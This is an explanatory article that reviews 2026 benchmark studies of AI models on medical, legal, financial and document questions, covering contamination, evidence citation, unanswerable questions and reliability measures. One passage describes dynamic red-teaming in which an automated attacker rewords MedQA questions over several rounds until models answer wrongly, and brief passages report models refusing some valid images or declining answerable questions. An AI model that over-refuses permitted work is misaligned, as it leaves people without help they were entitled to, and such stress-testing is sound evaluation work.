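Contamination can raise scores on any public benchmark, with or without images. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for it in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found close matches, along with the correct answer, for 13.8% of them.

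A question can be on the web without being in a model's training data, so the researchers also tested whether familiar wording helps. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions in two ways, once in different words and once describing the key people or things instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. On law questions, it fell from 63.5% to 43.7% with the indirect wording.

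A lawyer who knew the rule would usually recognise it in new wording, so a fall of 19.8 points is a warning sign. But the result is fragile, because there were only about 17 law questions and the fall amounts to three or four of them per model. Indirect wording also adds a step, which may make the questions harder for anyone. GPT-4o did no worse overall on the indirect questions, and it did better on its own paraphrases than on the originals. The paper's breakdown by subject implies an average of 66.0% on the original questions, but its breakdown by model gives 61.5%. Law is also missing from the paper's list of the 15 subjects with the most matches on the web.

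Another experiment by Reddy and Karmakar gives better evidence that models had seen the questions. They hid one wrong option and asked each model to supply the original text. Five of the six models reproduced it word for word between 13% and 21% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question, although some wrong options follow a predictable pattern. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is less convincing because it also counts cases where a model filled in a missing word, and language models learn to predict words from their context.

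Testers can get around memorisation by writing new variations of questions during the test. In dynamic red-teaming, an automated attacker keeps changing a question in search of a version that the model gets wrong. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, applied this method to MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The attacker started with questions that each model had answered correctly and had up to five rounds to get a wrong answer, using methods such as inverting the question or adding a distracting story. It succeeded on 94% of the questions, and on 69% for o4-mini, the most resistant model.

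Doctors and patients would encounter errors far less often than that, because the attacker saw the model's earlier replies and kept trying until it succeeded or ran out of rounds. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within five rounds 94% of the time. The questions were also text-only, so the result is evidence of how easily pressure and new wording can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, not of how well models read images.

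### Newer models and other kinds of document

Studies published later in 2026 also found mirages. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models across ten subject areas. A separate program that checks whether the picture matches the question, and withholds the answer if it doesn't, cut the rate to 7.5%. An organisation could add such a check without retraining the model, but the program correctly sorted pictures into relevant, unrelated and blank only 83.5% of the time.

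Training can help too. In October, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) described a method that stopped models from answering questions about blank images. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that weren't the ones in question, such as another patient's scan. In an office, the equivalent would be last year's accounts or the lease for the flat next door, which are harder to catch than a blank page because almost everything about them looks right. The trained models also refused to answer questions about some valid images.

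Published no-image results for the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are hard to find. The most recent models that Asadi and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the Microsoft tests suggests that later models use images better, so the exact percentages in these studies are a poor guide to current models. The weaknesses in the benchmarks are more lasting, because a question whose text reveals the answer has that flaw whichever model is tested.

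Results for financial and legal documents are also scarce, and the medical figures may not apply to them. A model can use general knowledge to guess a likely diagnosis, but not the rent in a private lease, so without the document it should get almost nothing right. With public documents, however, a model may have memorized a famous company's revenue from its training data and give the right figure without the annual report. A bank that tests a model on the reports of well-known companies could therefore be measuring what the model has memorized, which won't help with the accounts of a small private borrower.

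## Do correct answers rest on the right evidence in the document?

Removing the images is one way to find out whether a model needed a document to answer a question. Another is to have the model cite the places in the document its answer came from, and then check them.

### One question in four stages

Feng and colleagues built DocScope on this second idea. They gave each model a whole PDF, 51 pages long on average, and required it to return the pages that hold the evidence, a box around each relevant region, the facts it read there, and the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and 13 trained annotators worked out the answers and marked the evidence by hand. Of the 1,124 questions, 649 need evidence from more than one page, and 78 have no answer in the document.

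The instructions to the models include an invented example about a company's revenue growth. A good response cites page 5, draws one box around the 2023 revenue of $5.2 billion and another around the 2022 revenue of $4.6 billion, states each figure in its own sentence, and concludes that revenue rose by about 13%.

Now suppose the same table has a row for the company's European division, whose revenue rose from $2.3 billion to $2.6 billion. A model that read this row would also answer 13%. It would have found the right page and given the right answer, but used the wrong row and figures. A test that scores only answers would give it full marks. An auditor who followed the citation would find figures for the division instead of the whole company. The same mistake would probably produce a wrong answer next year, because the division and the company are unlikely to grow at the same rate again.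 Judges and clinicians need the right source for similar reasons. A clause may read the same in the signed contract and in an abandoned draft, and a dose may be the same in the tables for adults and for children, but a revision to either version could make them differ.

Feng and colleagues grade each stage separately. They grade regions and facts only on pages the model identified correctly, so one missed page doesn't count against it three times. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, decides whether the model's boxes cover each region the annotators marked. The boxes need not be tight, so one around a whole table counts as covering any row in it. Recall *R* is the share of marked regions that the boxes fully cover, and precision *P* is roughly the share of boxes that cover a marked region. Strict region F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Fact consistency is the share of facts that agree with the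 annotators' record.

### Correct answers with incomplete support

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 78.9%, but its strict region F1 was only 39.7%, and its fact consistency was 68.7%. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct answers with a complete evidence chain, and the share with all the right pages and facts, ignoring the boxes.

| Model | Accuracy | Strict region F1 | Fact consistency | Complete chain | Right pages and facts |
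|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 39.7% | 68.7% | 14% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 42.9% | 77.4% | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 44.5% | 72.1% | 23% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 29% | 57% |

Among these four models, the more accurate ones supplied complete evidence chains less often. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied a complete chain for about one in seven of its correct answers.

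Feng and colleagues classify 19% of GPT-5.4's correct answers as completely unreliable. That label is too strong, because it applies to any answer whose pages, regions and facts are each incomplete, even if the answer cites most of the evidence.

Some well-supported answers also fail the test. Reviewers checked 150 instances from three models' output for evidence that the annotators had overlooked. The annotators had missed essential evidence in only four, but in 16 another page could also have supported the answer. A fact also counts only if it comes immediately before a citation in the prescribed form, with the right page number, so a model can read a figure correctly and lose credit for a punctuation error.

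### Reading a region and drawing a box

Locating a region by its coordinates is a different skill from reading what is in it. A person can quote a sentence from a contract without knowing what fraction of the way down the page it starts. A model might therefore score low on regions because it gives inaccurate coordinates, even if it used the right passage.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also asked models for boxes, using 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs. Their strict measure gives credit only if the answer is correct and the citation points to the right evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for answer quality and 59.0 on the strict measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.1 and 76.0, and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 and 17.5. A buyer who compared only answer quality would have had almost no reason to prefer one of the three.

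Gemini 3.1 Pro found 66.0% of the necessary regions in CiteVQA and GPT-5.4 only 31.0%, the reverse of their order in DocScope. This may be because CiteVQA penalises large boxes and DocScope accepts them. CiteVQA counts a region as found only if the overlap between the model's box and the reference box is at least half of the total area they cover. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.4 drew two large boxes over a financial table that happened to include the right row. When the researchers supplied only the relevant pages, it drew one small box around a row several entries away. The large boxes got credit for the region, although the model may not have identified the right row.

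In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested whether correct answers lack proper evidence because models have trouble marking its location on the page. They ran six open models on 719 CiteVQA questions and changed only how the models cited evidence. The models either gave coordinates or quoted the document word for word, in which case separate software located each quotation on the page. With coordinates, between 82% and 97% of correct answers lacked proper evidence. With quotations, the figure fell to between 39% and 65%, while the quality of the answers hardly changed.

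The coordinates therefore caused much of the failure, but much of it remained without them. The last column of the DocScope table leads to a similar estimate for stronger models. Without the boxes, roughly 60% of correct answers have all the right pages and facts, up from 29%. About two in five still have a gap that a checker would have to fill. The 60% estimate is more useful for an accountant who only needs the right page and the right figure.

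Models can also be trained to cite evidence better. *MCite-RL* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether the region a model cited directly and sufficiently supported its answer to finance questions from FinRAGBench-V. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 28% of the time, and a model with only 3 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to cite, passed 33%. General models have also improved. On Ma and colleagues' strict measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.0, while the quality of their answers rose by only four points. GPT-5.2 scored 33.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well do better again, but nobody seems to have published evidence-chain results for them.

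### Where the evidence chain breaks

Feng and colleagues gave four models progressively more help to find out which stage causes the most wrong answers. They first supplied only the correct pages, then added the coordinates of the correct regions, and finally wrote out the facts. The pages alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a weaker open model, by 11.6. Adding the coordinates helped little. Writing out the facts produced the largest gain for every model and raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy to 92.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is fact extraction, which includes reading values from tables and charts.

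The study's design favours this conclusion. A model given the facts in writing already has most of the answer, so supplying them was likely to help the most. The coordinates were given only as numbers in the prompt, and an enlarged picture of the region might have helped more. A manual review of nearly 200 errors is stronger evidence for the conclusion. In cases where a model had largely found the right place but stated the wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors were misreadings of tables, charts, text or other visual detail. Even with every fact supplied, Sonnet 4.6 got 8% of the questions wrong.

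*Sci-MMR* (2026), which covers newer models and scientific visuals, reports a different breakdown of errors. Failure to reach or locate the evidence accounts for 40.1% of errors, ranging from 37% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Kimi K2.7. Misinterpretation accounts for 27.5%, and errors in extracting visual detail for only 3.1%. The categories don't match DocScope's exactly, and some of what Feng and colleagues call misreading may count as misinterpretation in *Sci-MMR*. The type of error matters in practice because a better search tool would help a model that can't find the right chart, but not one that misreads it.

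DocScope's documents also differ from the files that lawyers, bankers and doctors use. They come from a general collection of web PDFs with the most specialised files removed, and annotators and adjudicators later dropped 135 questions as incomprehensible, unreasonable or too specialised. The results therefore apply to professional files only by analogy. Specialised vocabulary and denser tables would probably make the task harder, although training on a lot of legal or medical text might offset some of that difficulty.

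### Professional files of several hundred pages

*XL-DocBench* comes closer to professional work. Of its 1,519 questions, 311 cover law and regulation, 333 finance and business, and 294 medicine. A model drafted 3,550 questions, each combining several branches of a document's tree of chapters and sections. A draft was kept only if leaving out any one of those branches made it unanswerable. Then 194 experts answered the questions again using the full documents, marked the supporting pages and quotations, and repaired or rejected ambiguous items.

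The headline accuracy depends only on the answer, so a system can get full credit without finding the pages the experts marked. The scoring may also be looser than a professional would accept. The paper describes an exact match for whole numbers, but the simplified scoring code printed with it accepts any number within 5% of the right one. On a balance sheet, this would allow an error of $50 million in a figure of $1 billion.

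The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in several setups. "Text" means the model received text extracted from the pages, and "images" means it received pictures of them. SimpleDoc, like MDocAgent, searches a document and passes selected material to a model. The last column gives accuracy without the unanswerable questions, which make up about 14% of the set. It is calculated as (*o* − 0.14*u*)/0.86, where *o* is the overall accuracy and *u* is the share of unanswerable questions that the system correctly declined.

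| System | Overall | Law | Finance | Medicine | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 42.5% | 60.7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 39.8% | 38.9% | 38.1% | 41.2% | 66.8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 37.3% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 38.1% | 70.6% | 32% |
| MDocAgent with GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 35.4% | 35.1% | 33.7% | 22.0% | 37% |
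| GPT-5.2, text | 30.9% | 28.9% | 26.7% | 33.7% | 83.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, images | 26.9% | 29.6% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 44.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 22.9% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 22.1% | 88.3% | 12% |

No system in the test answered even half of the questions in law, finance or medicine correctly. SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 did noticeably better on scientific documents, at 52.3%. Every model tested with both extracted text and page images did better with the text, by 2.5 to 10.4 points, so seeing the page layout did not make up for the difficulty of reading images.

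Accuracy fell on longer documents for all the models that read them directly, even those that can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, so having room for the whole document did not prevent the drop. The distance between pieces of evidence may be part of the reason. In DocScope, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially as the gaps between the relevant pages grew, but it mattered little whether the evidence came early or late in the document.

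The XL-DocBench team lowered these scores by removing easier questions, but that can explain only part of why they are low. If the best system had answered all 585 discarded questions correctly, it would have scored about 60% on the 2,104 that the experts verified. But even the full set was unusual, because the team designed the questions to draw on several parts of a document, while many office requests concern a single clause or figure.

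Some of them are also questions that no professional would ask. In the *XL-DocBench* dataset, one legal item requires subtracting a number of court cases from a parliamentary assistant's pay in euros. A medical item multiplies 5.8 million new cases of heart disease by nine months of a treatment recommended after bypass surgery, as if every patient had had the operation. The experts could confirm that the numbers are in the documents, but failing such an item doesn't show that a model would be unreliable in a lawyer's or doctor's work.

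On the released dataset, GPT-5.4 reading the text by itself leads with 38.4%, while SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 falls from 44.0% to 36.2%. The team removed 174 questions whose sources were not approved for this use, leaving 1,345, and released a stricter scoring program with them. The removal cannot explain the whole fall, because even if SimpleDoc had answered all 174 questions correctly, losing them would have lowered its score only to 36.7%. The paper's reported advantage for searching over reading the whole text therefore depended at least partly on how the team scored the answers.

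### When the answer is not in the document

Unanswerable questions test whether a model declines to answer when the document lacks the evidence. In *XL-DocBench*, GPT-5.2 with page images did this best, declining 88.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it got only about 12% of the answerable ones right. More than half of its correct responses were refusals. A program that declined every question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones, so the 88.3% means little without the share of answerable questions that GPT-5.2 wrongly declined, which the paper does not report.

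Part of GPT-5.2's caution may come from missing pages. The researchers limited it to about 205,000 tokens of extracted text, and the average document has 227,000. A model that isn't given the end of a file will decline more questions as unanswerable, and it gets credit when the full file doesn't contain the answer either. This can't be the full explanation, because Kimi-K2.5 had the same limit and declined only 39.7% of the unanswerable questions.

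DocScope has too few unanswerable questions to rank models with similar scores. The percentages that Feng and colleagues report are consistent with about 49 such questions, so each is worth about two percentage points, but the larger gaps are still informative. GPT-5.4 correctly declined to answer 44.9% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.5%. Qwen3-VL-235B reached 85.7% although its overall accuracy was only 51.4%, so a model's overall accuracy and how often it correctly declines do not rise together.

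Search software can make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In XL-DocBench, GPT-5.4 declined 70.6% of them when it read the text without search software, 60.7% inside the search tool SimpleDoc and 22.0% inside another, MDocAgent. The XL-DocBench team attributes this to searches that return partly relevant pages, which push the model towards an answer. Inside MDocAgent, all five models tested declined between 18.7% and 24.8% of the time, including two that had declined more than 78% with the text alone. A law firm that tested one of those two models with the text alone and then installed it behind a search tool like MDocAgent would get far more invented answers than it expected from the test.

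## Which failures does an average score hide?

Most benchmark scores average the results of running each question once, and two models with the same average can fail in very different ways. Pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, helps tell them apart. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. When *p* is 90%, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A company could truthfully report either figure for the same model.

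Pass@k makes sense in programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. A lawyer who gets four different answers about a break clause has no such test and would have to read the lease. Pass^k is more relevant when people act on each answer as it arrives.

The 66% figure is based on the assumption that the model is equally likely to fail on every question. The table compares three imaginary systems, each 90% accurate on average.

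| How the system fails | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success on every question | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always right on eight questions in ten, 50% chance on the other two | 98.75% | 81% |
| Always right on nine questions in ten, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The first row is the worst case for repeated use, because pass^4 can't fall below 66% if average accuracy is 90%. A buyer who knows only the average can't tell which row describes the system.

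Small error rates also compound when a job has many steps. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model that is right 96–98% of the time can still fail most multi-step jobs. At 97% accuracy per step, if errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake drops below half at the 23rd step.

### All-pass grading in legal research

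A single legal answer also has many parts that must all be right. For Legal Research Bench, Drozdov and colleagues recruited 15 practising attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience. The attorneys spent about four hours on each of the 413 questions. They invented new facts so that models couldn't just recall a published answer, and gave a date wherever the law might change. A second attorney reviewed each question.

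In one example, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance firm. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. A model has to work out whether the haulage company may stop paying and whether the finance firm is responsible for the defects. The marking scheme for this question has 12 criteria.

The benchmark grades each answer on an average of 9.4 criteria. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. The attorneys judged every criterion to be necessary and the full set to be sufficient for a correct answer. An answer passes all-pass grading only if it meets every criterion and every web address it cites is valid and leads to the correct authority.

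Each of the 13 models could search the web and a database of court decisions, read what it found, and take up to three hours. The researchers also ran the models without these tools. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Partial credit | All-pass | All-pass without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 38.5% | 7.3% |
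| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.9% | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 20.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 12.6% | 2.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.8 but gave fewer complete answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less than five points behind Opus 4.8 on partial credit but gave about half as many complete answers. Without tools, Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% partial credit, although fewer than one in ten of its answers met every requirement.

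Some failures were more serious than small omissions. Out of every 100 answers from the 13 models, about 27 passed, 30 missed at least one three-point criterion, 39 missed only criteria worth one or two points, and four met every criterion but failed the source check. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria but cited no authority, while Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities and missed one criterion.

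An answer can earn a high score through partial credit even when its main conclusion is wrong. If a marking scheme gives three points for the main conclusion and two for each of eight other criteria, an answer that misses only the conclusion earns 16 points out of 19, or 84%, which is close to the best model's average.

The overall all-pass rate also hides large differences between fields of law. Averaged across models, the rate was 44.2% for health law and 14.9% for family law, and no model passed more than 24.4% of the family law questions. Questions that required reconciling several authorities, or conflicting ones, had a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Every model did worse on these questions, and longer marking schemes do not explain the difference.

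All-pass grading may be too strict for some uses. A lawyer who wants a first draft can add a missing statute, so an answer that meets eight of nine criteria is much more useful to them than one that meets two. Partial credit measures this usefulness reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how many answers a client could safely act on without a lawyer's corrections.

### Why errors cluster

If a model met each criterion 85.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet 9.4 criteria in a row about 23% of the time (0.854^9.4). Opus 4.8's actual rate was 42.9%. The same calculation gives about 3% for GPT-5.4-mini, whose actual rate was 12.6%.

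The errors must therefore cluster, with several in some answers and none in others. Opus 4.8 missed an average of about 1.4 criteria per question (14.6% of 9.4). Since 57% of its answers failed, the failed answers missed about 2.4 each. These figures are approximate because partial credit weights some criteria more than others.

One likely cause is that the criteria depend on each other. A model that overlooks the controlling statute will probably also miss its exception and the case that interprets it. Some questions are also harder than others for every model. Finally, marking schemes vary in length, which raises the average above 23% even if errors are independent. The pass rate was 41.8% for questions with six criteria or fewer and 15.2% for those with 13 or more.

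Users benefit when errors cluster in fewer answers, because the same number of errors then leaves more answers completely correct. But a lawyer benefits fully only if they can tell which answers are correct, and length and polish don't help with that. Most models wrote far more than the attorneys, whose answers averaged 536 words, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320.

### How would lawyers score?

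GPT-5.4 marked all the answers. To check its marking, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark 45 answers to 15 of the questions, which involved 341 separate judgements. GPT-5.4's marking matched the majority of attorneys on 87.4% of these judgements, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%. This comparison favours GPT-5.4 because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's. GPT-5.4's marking matched the majority on whether the whole answer passed for 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%), compared with 87.9% agreement among the attorneys.

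The marking is therefore about as dependable as a lawyer's, and slightly strict, so the true pass rates may be a little higher. The checks also show that lawyers disagree about roughly one answer in eight, so a good lawyer would presumably score below 100%. Nobody knows how far below, because Drozdov and colleagues report no results for lawyers who answered the questions themselves, so 42.9% could be well below a busy associate's score or above it.

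Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark, compared AI products with lawyers in a separate study in October 2025. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. All four scored higher than the lawyers on accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. Ambrogi (2025), in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, considers the study weaker because the three biggest AI research platforms did not take part.

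That absence limits what we can learn from the study about the tools many firms use, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between the tested products and the lawyers. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model with a low all-pass rate does worse than a human. But it can't serve as the human baseline that Legal Research Bench lacks, because the questions and marking were different. The averages also don't show whether the lawyers and the software made the same kinds of mistake. The AI products did well on most types of question but not on surveys of the law in all 50 states, where an error about one state may be enough to mislead a client.

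Models have improved since the original tests. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard that Drozdov and colleagues maintain, with an all-pass rate of 55.77%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Opus 5 followed, both on 55.29%. These rates match 116 and 115 questions out of 208, the size of the benchmark's held-out test set, so first and second place are probably one question apart. The figure of 42.9% covers all 413 questions and isn't strictly comparable, but the best models now seem to answer more than half of these questions completely.

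### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Legal Research Bench runs each question only once, so it can't measure consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, with much easier questions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched the benchmark on 24 November 2026. For one question, a model must say how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

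The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model passes a family on the strict measure, family pass^4, only if it answers all the variations correctly on every run.

The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the model at 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra, which therefore failed about ten of the 136 families. All five scored 100% on the lenient measure, family pass@4, so they could do the tasks but did not do so every time.

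These errors cluster as well. A model that runs four times on each of a family's four variations must get all 16 answers right to pass that family. At 97% accuracy with independent errors, it would pass only 61% of families. The leading models passed far more, presumably because most of their errors fell in a few families.

The lenient measure, which reflects what a model can do with several attempts, is of almost no use for choosing between models. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict measure ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

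The strict scores overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the exam's questions were selected for model failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. They describe the tasks as ones that most people can complete, which is a lower standard than getting every variation right on every attempt. People also sometimes make mistakes on these tasks, such as miscounting mugs.

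Pictures of mugs and signs are very different from contracts and medical records, but reading a chart requires some of the same skills, such as following lines and counting marks. According to Rojas, mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, with position, direction or path accounting for 31% and counting for 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text. These results are a good reason to repeat questions about charts and scanned forms during testing, although they can't be used to predict how often a model will fail on them.

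### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, use 12 measures for four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their formula for the consistency of outcomes, (2*p* − 1)², comes from *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of an outcome that is a success with probability *p* and a failure otherwise. This variance is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula.

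Consistency, calculated as (2p − 1)² where p is the success rate, falls from 0.64 for a task with a 90% success rate to 0 for one with a 50% success rate. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an airline's AI agent approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, so customers with identical claims would get different decisions. If approval is correct, the agent's success rate is 60% and its consistency is 0.04.

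The measure records only success or failure, so a model that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent. It also slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, a system that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

To measure robustness, the researchers introduced faults into the software tools, changed data formats and rephrased instructions, then divided accuracy after each change by accuracy before it. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but some were still sensitive to wording. An organisation that tests a system with one carefully written prompt may therefore get better results than staff who phrase the same request in their own way.

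Predictability includes both calibration, the match between stated confidence and overall accuracy, and discrimination, whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check.

The researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times with the same instructions. Where a model had a setting for randomness, the researchers set it to zero, but results still varied.

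Reliability rose much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models tested did worse than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The study covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and doesn't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

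### Does higher accuracy bring reliability with it?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that measuring reliability separately would be unnecessary only if a model were perfectly accurate, because it would then always be consistent. They consider perfect accuracy a long way off for realistic tasks, but higher accuracy starts to guarantee some consistency well before that point. If average accuracy is *a*, average consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%.

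Humanity's First Exam also supports the objection to some extent. The difference between the lenient and strict measures was only 7.6 points for the most reliable model, but 80.1 for the least reliable. Near the top of the scale, a more accurate model is very likely to be more consistent.

When success rates are low, the consistency score can fall as a model improves. Suppose an old model fails a task on every run and a new one succeeds half the time. The new model is better, but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the weak trend in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found could come from tasks that models complete only some of the time. Reporting pass^k alongside consistency would help, because pass^k rises whenever the success rate does.

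This flaw doesn't explain the results for discrimination, which matter more to someone deciding which answers to check. A model can become more accurate without getting better at indicating which of its answers are wrong. If anything, rarer mistakes make that signal more valuable, since reviewers who see 50 correct answers in a row are likely to read the 51st less carefully.

The Decision Index, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, scores confidence directly. It is mainly for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Each question earns 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²) points, where *p* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Raising confidence from 60% to 95% increases the score for a right answer from 92 points to almost 100, but cuts the score for a wrong answer from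 32 to about 5.

The index includes 1,500 résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers, and scores the 15 answers about each one as a single decision. Another part checks whether the model makes the same choice when the options are reordered or the wording changes. This comes closer to measuring reliability than an ordinary average does, but the index still combines six tests into one number.

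### Current results in finance

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions based on the work of entry-level financial analysts. In the firm's first published analysis, no model averaged above 58% with partial credit, or above 46% when the answer had to be perfect. Models could handle simple retrieval, but in financial modelling, one of the two hardest of the nine categories, no model scored above 23%. A bank that mainly wanted help with financial modelling would expect far too much if it relied on the 58% average.

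Scores have risen quickly. The best partial-credit score was 60.60% by 30 August, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from a company that sells research software. By early October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first of 73 models with 65.40%, presumably using the same scoring rule.

Two other leaderboards are part of the *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI models. One covers long projects in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, and the other covers accounting. A fourth test, Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), covers long credit agreements. The table gives the highest score listed for each.

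| Benchmark | Type of work | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | Analyst research | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% |
| CorpFin | Credit agreements | Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

The tests have different tasks and scoring rules, so the table doesn't show that accounting is harder for AI than banking. The ranking within a test can also be uncertain. In accounting, for example, Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% with a margin of error of 4.0 points, and Fable 5.1 scored 61.0% with a margin of 3.7 points.

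Vals AI stopped running the CorpFin benchmark on new models in August because performance had "saturated", even though the best model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The top three models were within two points of each other, so the test had become less useful for ranking them. The remaining errors could come from very hard questions or from mistakes in the answer key. Either way, they give a lender reason to check a model's reading of a credit agreement.

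Mercor has also written new questions for existing benchmarks, including CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers. Muse Spark 1.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.2% to 96.4% on the original version and 84.7% to 86.4% on the extended one, where their error rates were roughly three to four times as high. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the old ones in training. Either way, a score of 96% on the public charts did not guarantee similar accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

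In finance, Deep FinResearch Bench compares AI with people by grading whole research reports. Professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31, according to AllMind. The result was the opposite in the legal study, but the difference may be due to the task as much as the profession, since a full report demands more judgement than a single research question.

### Errors of equal frequency and unequal harm

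Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents, both 80% accurate. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes seconds to fix. The other occasionally deletes shared documents permanently, so no organisation would treat the two as equivalent.

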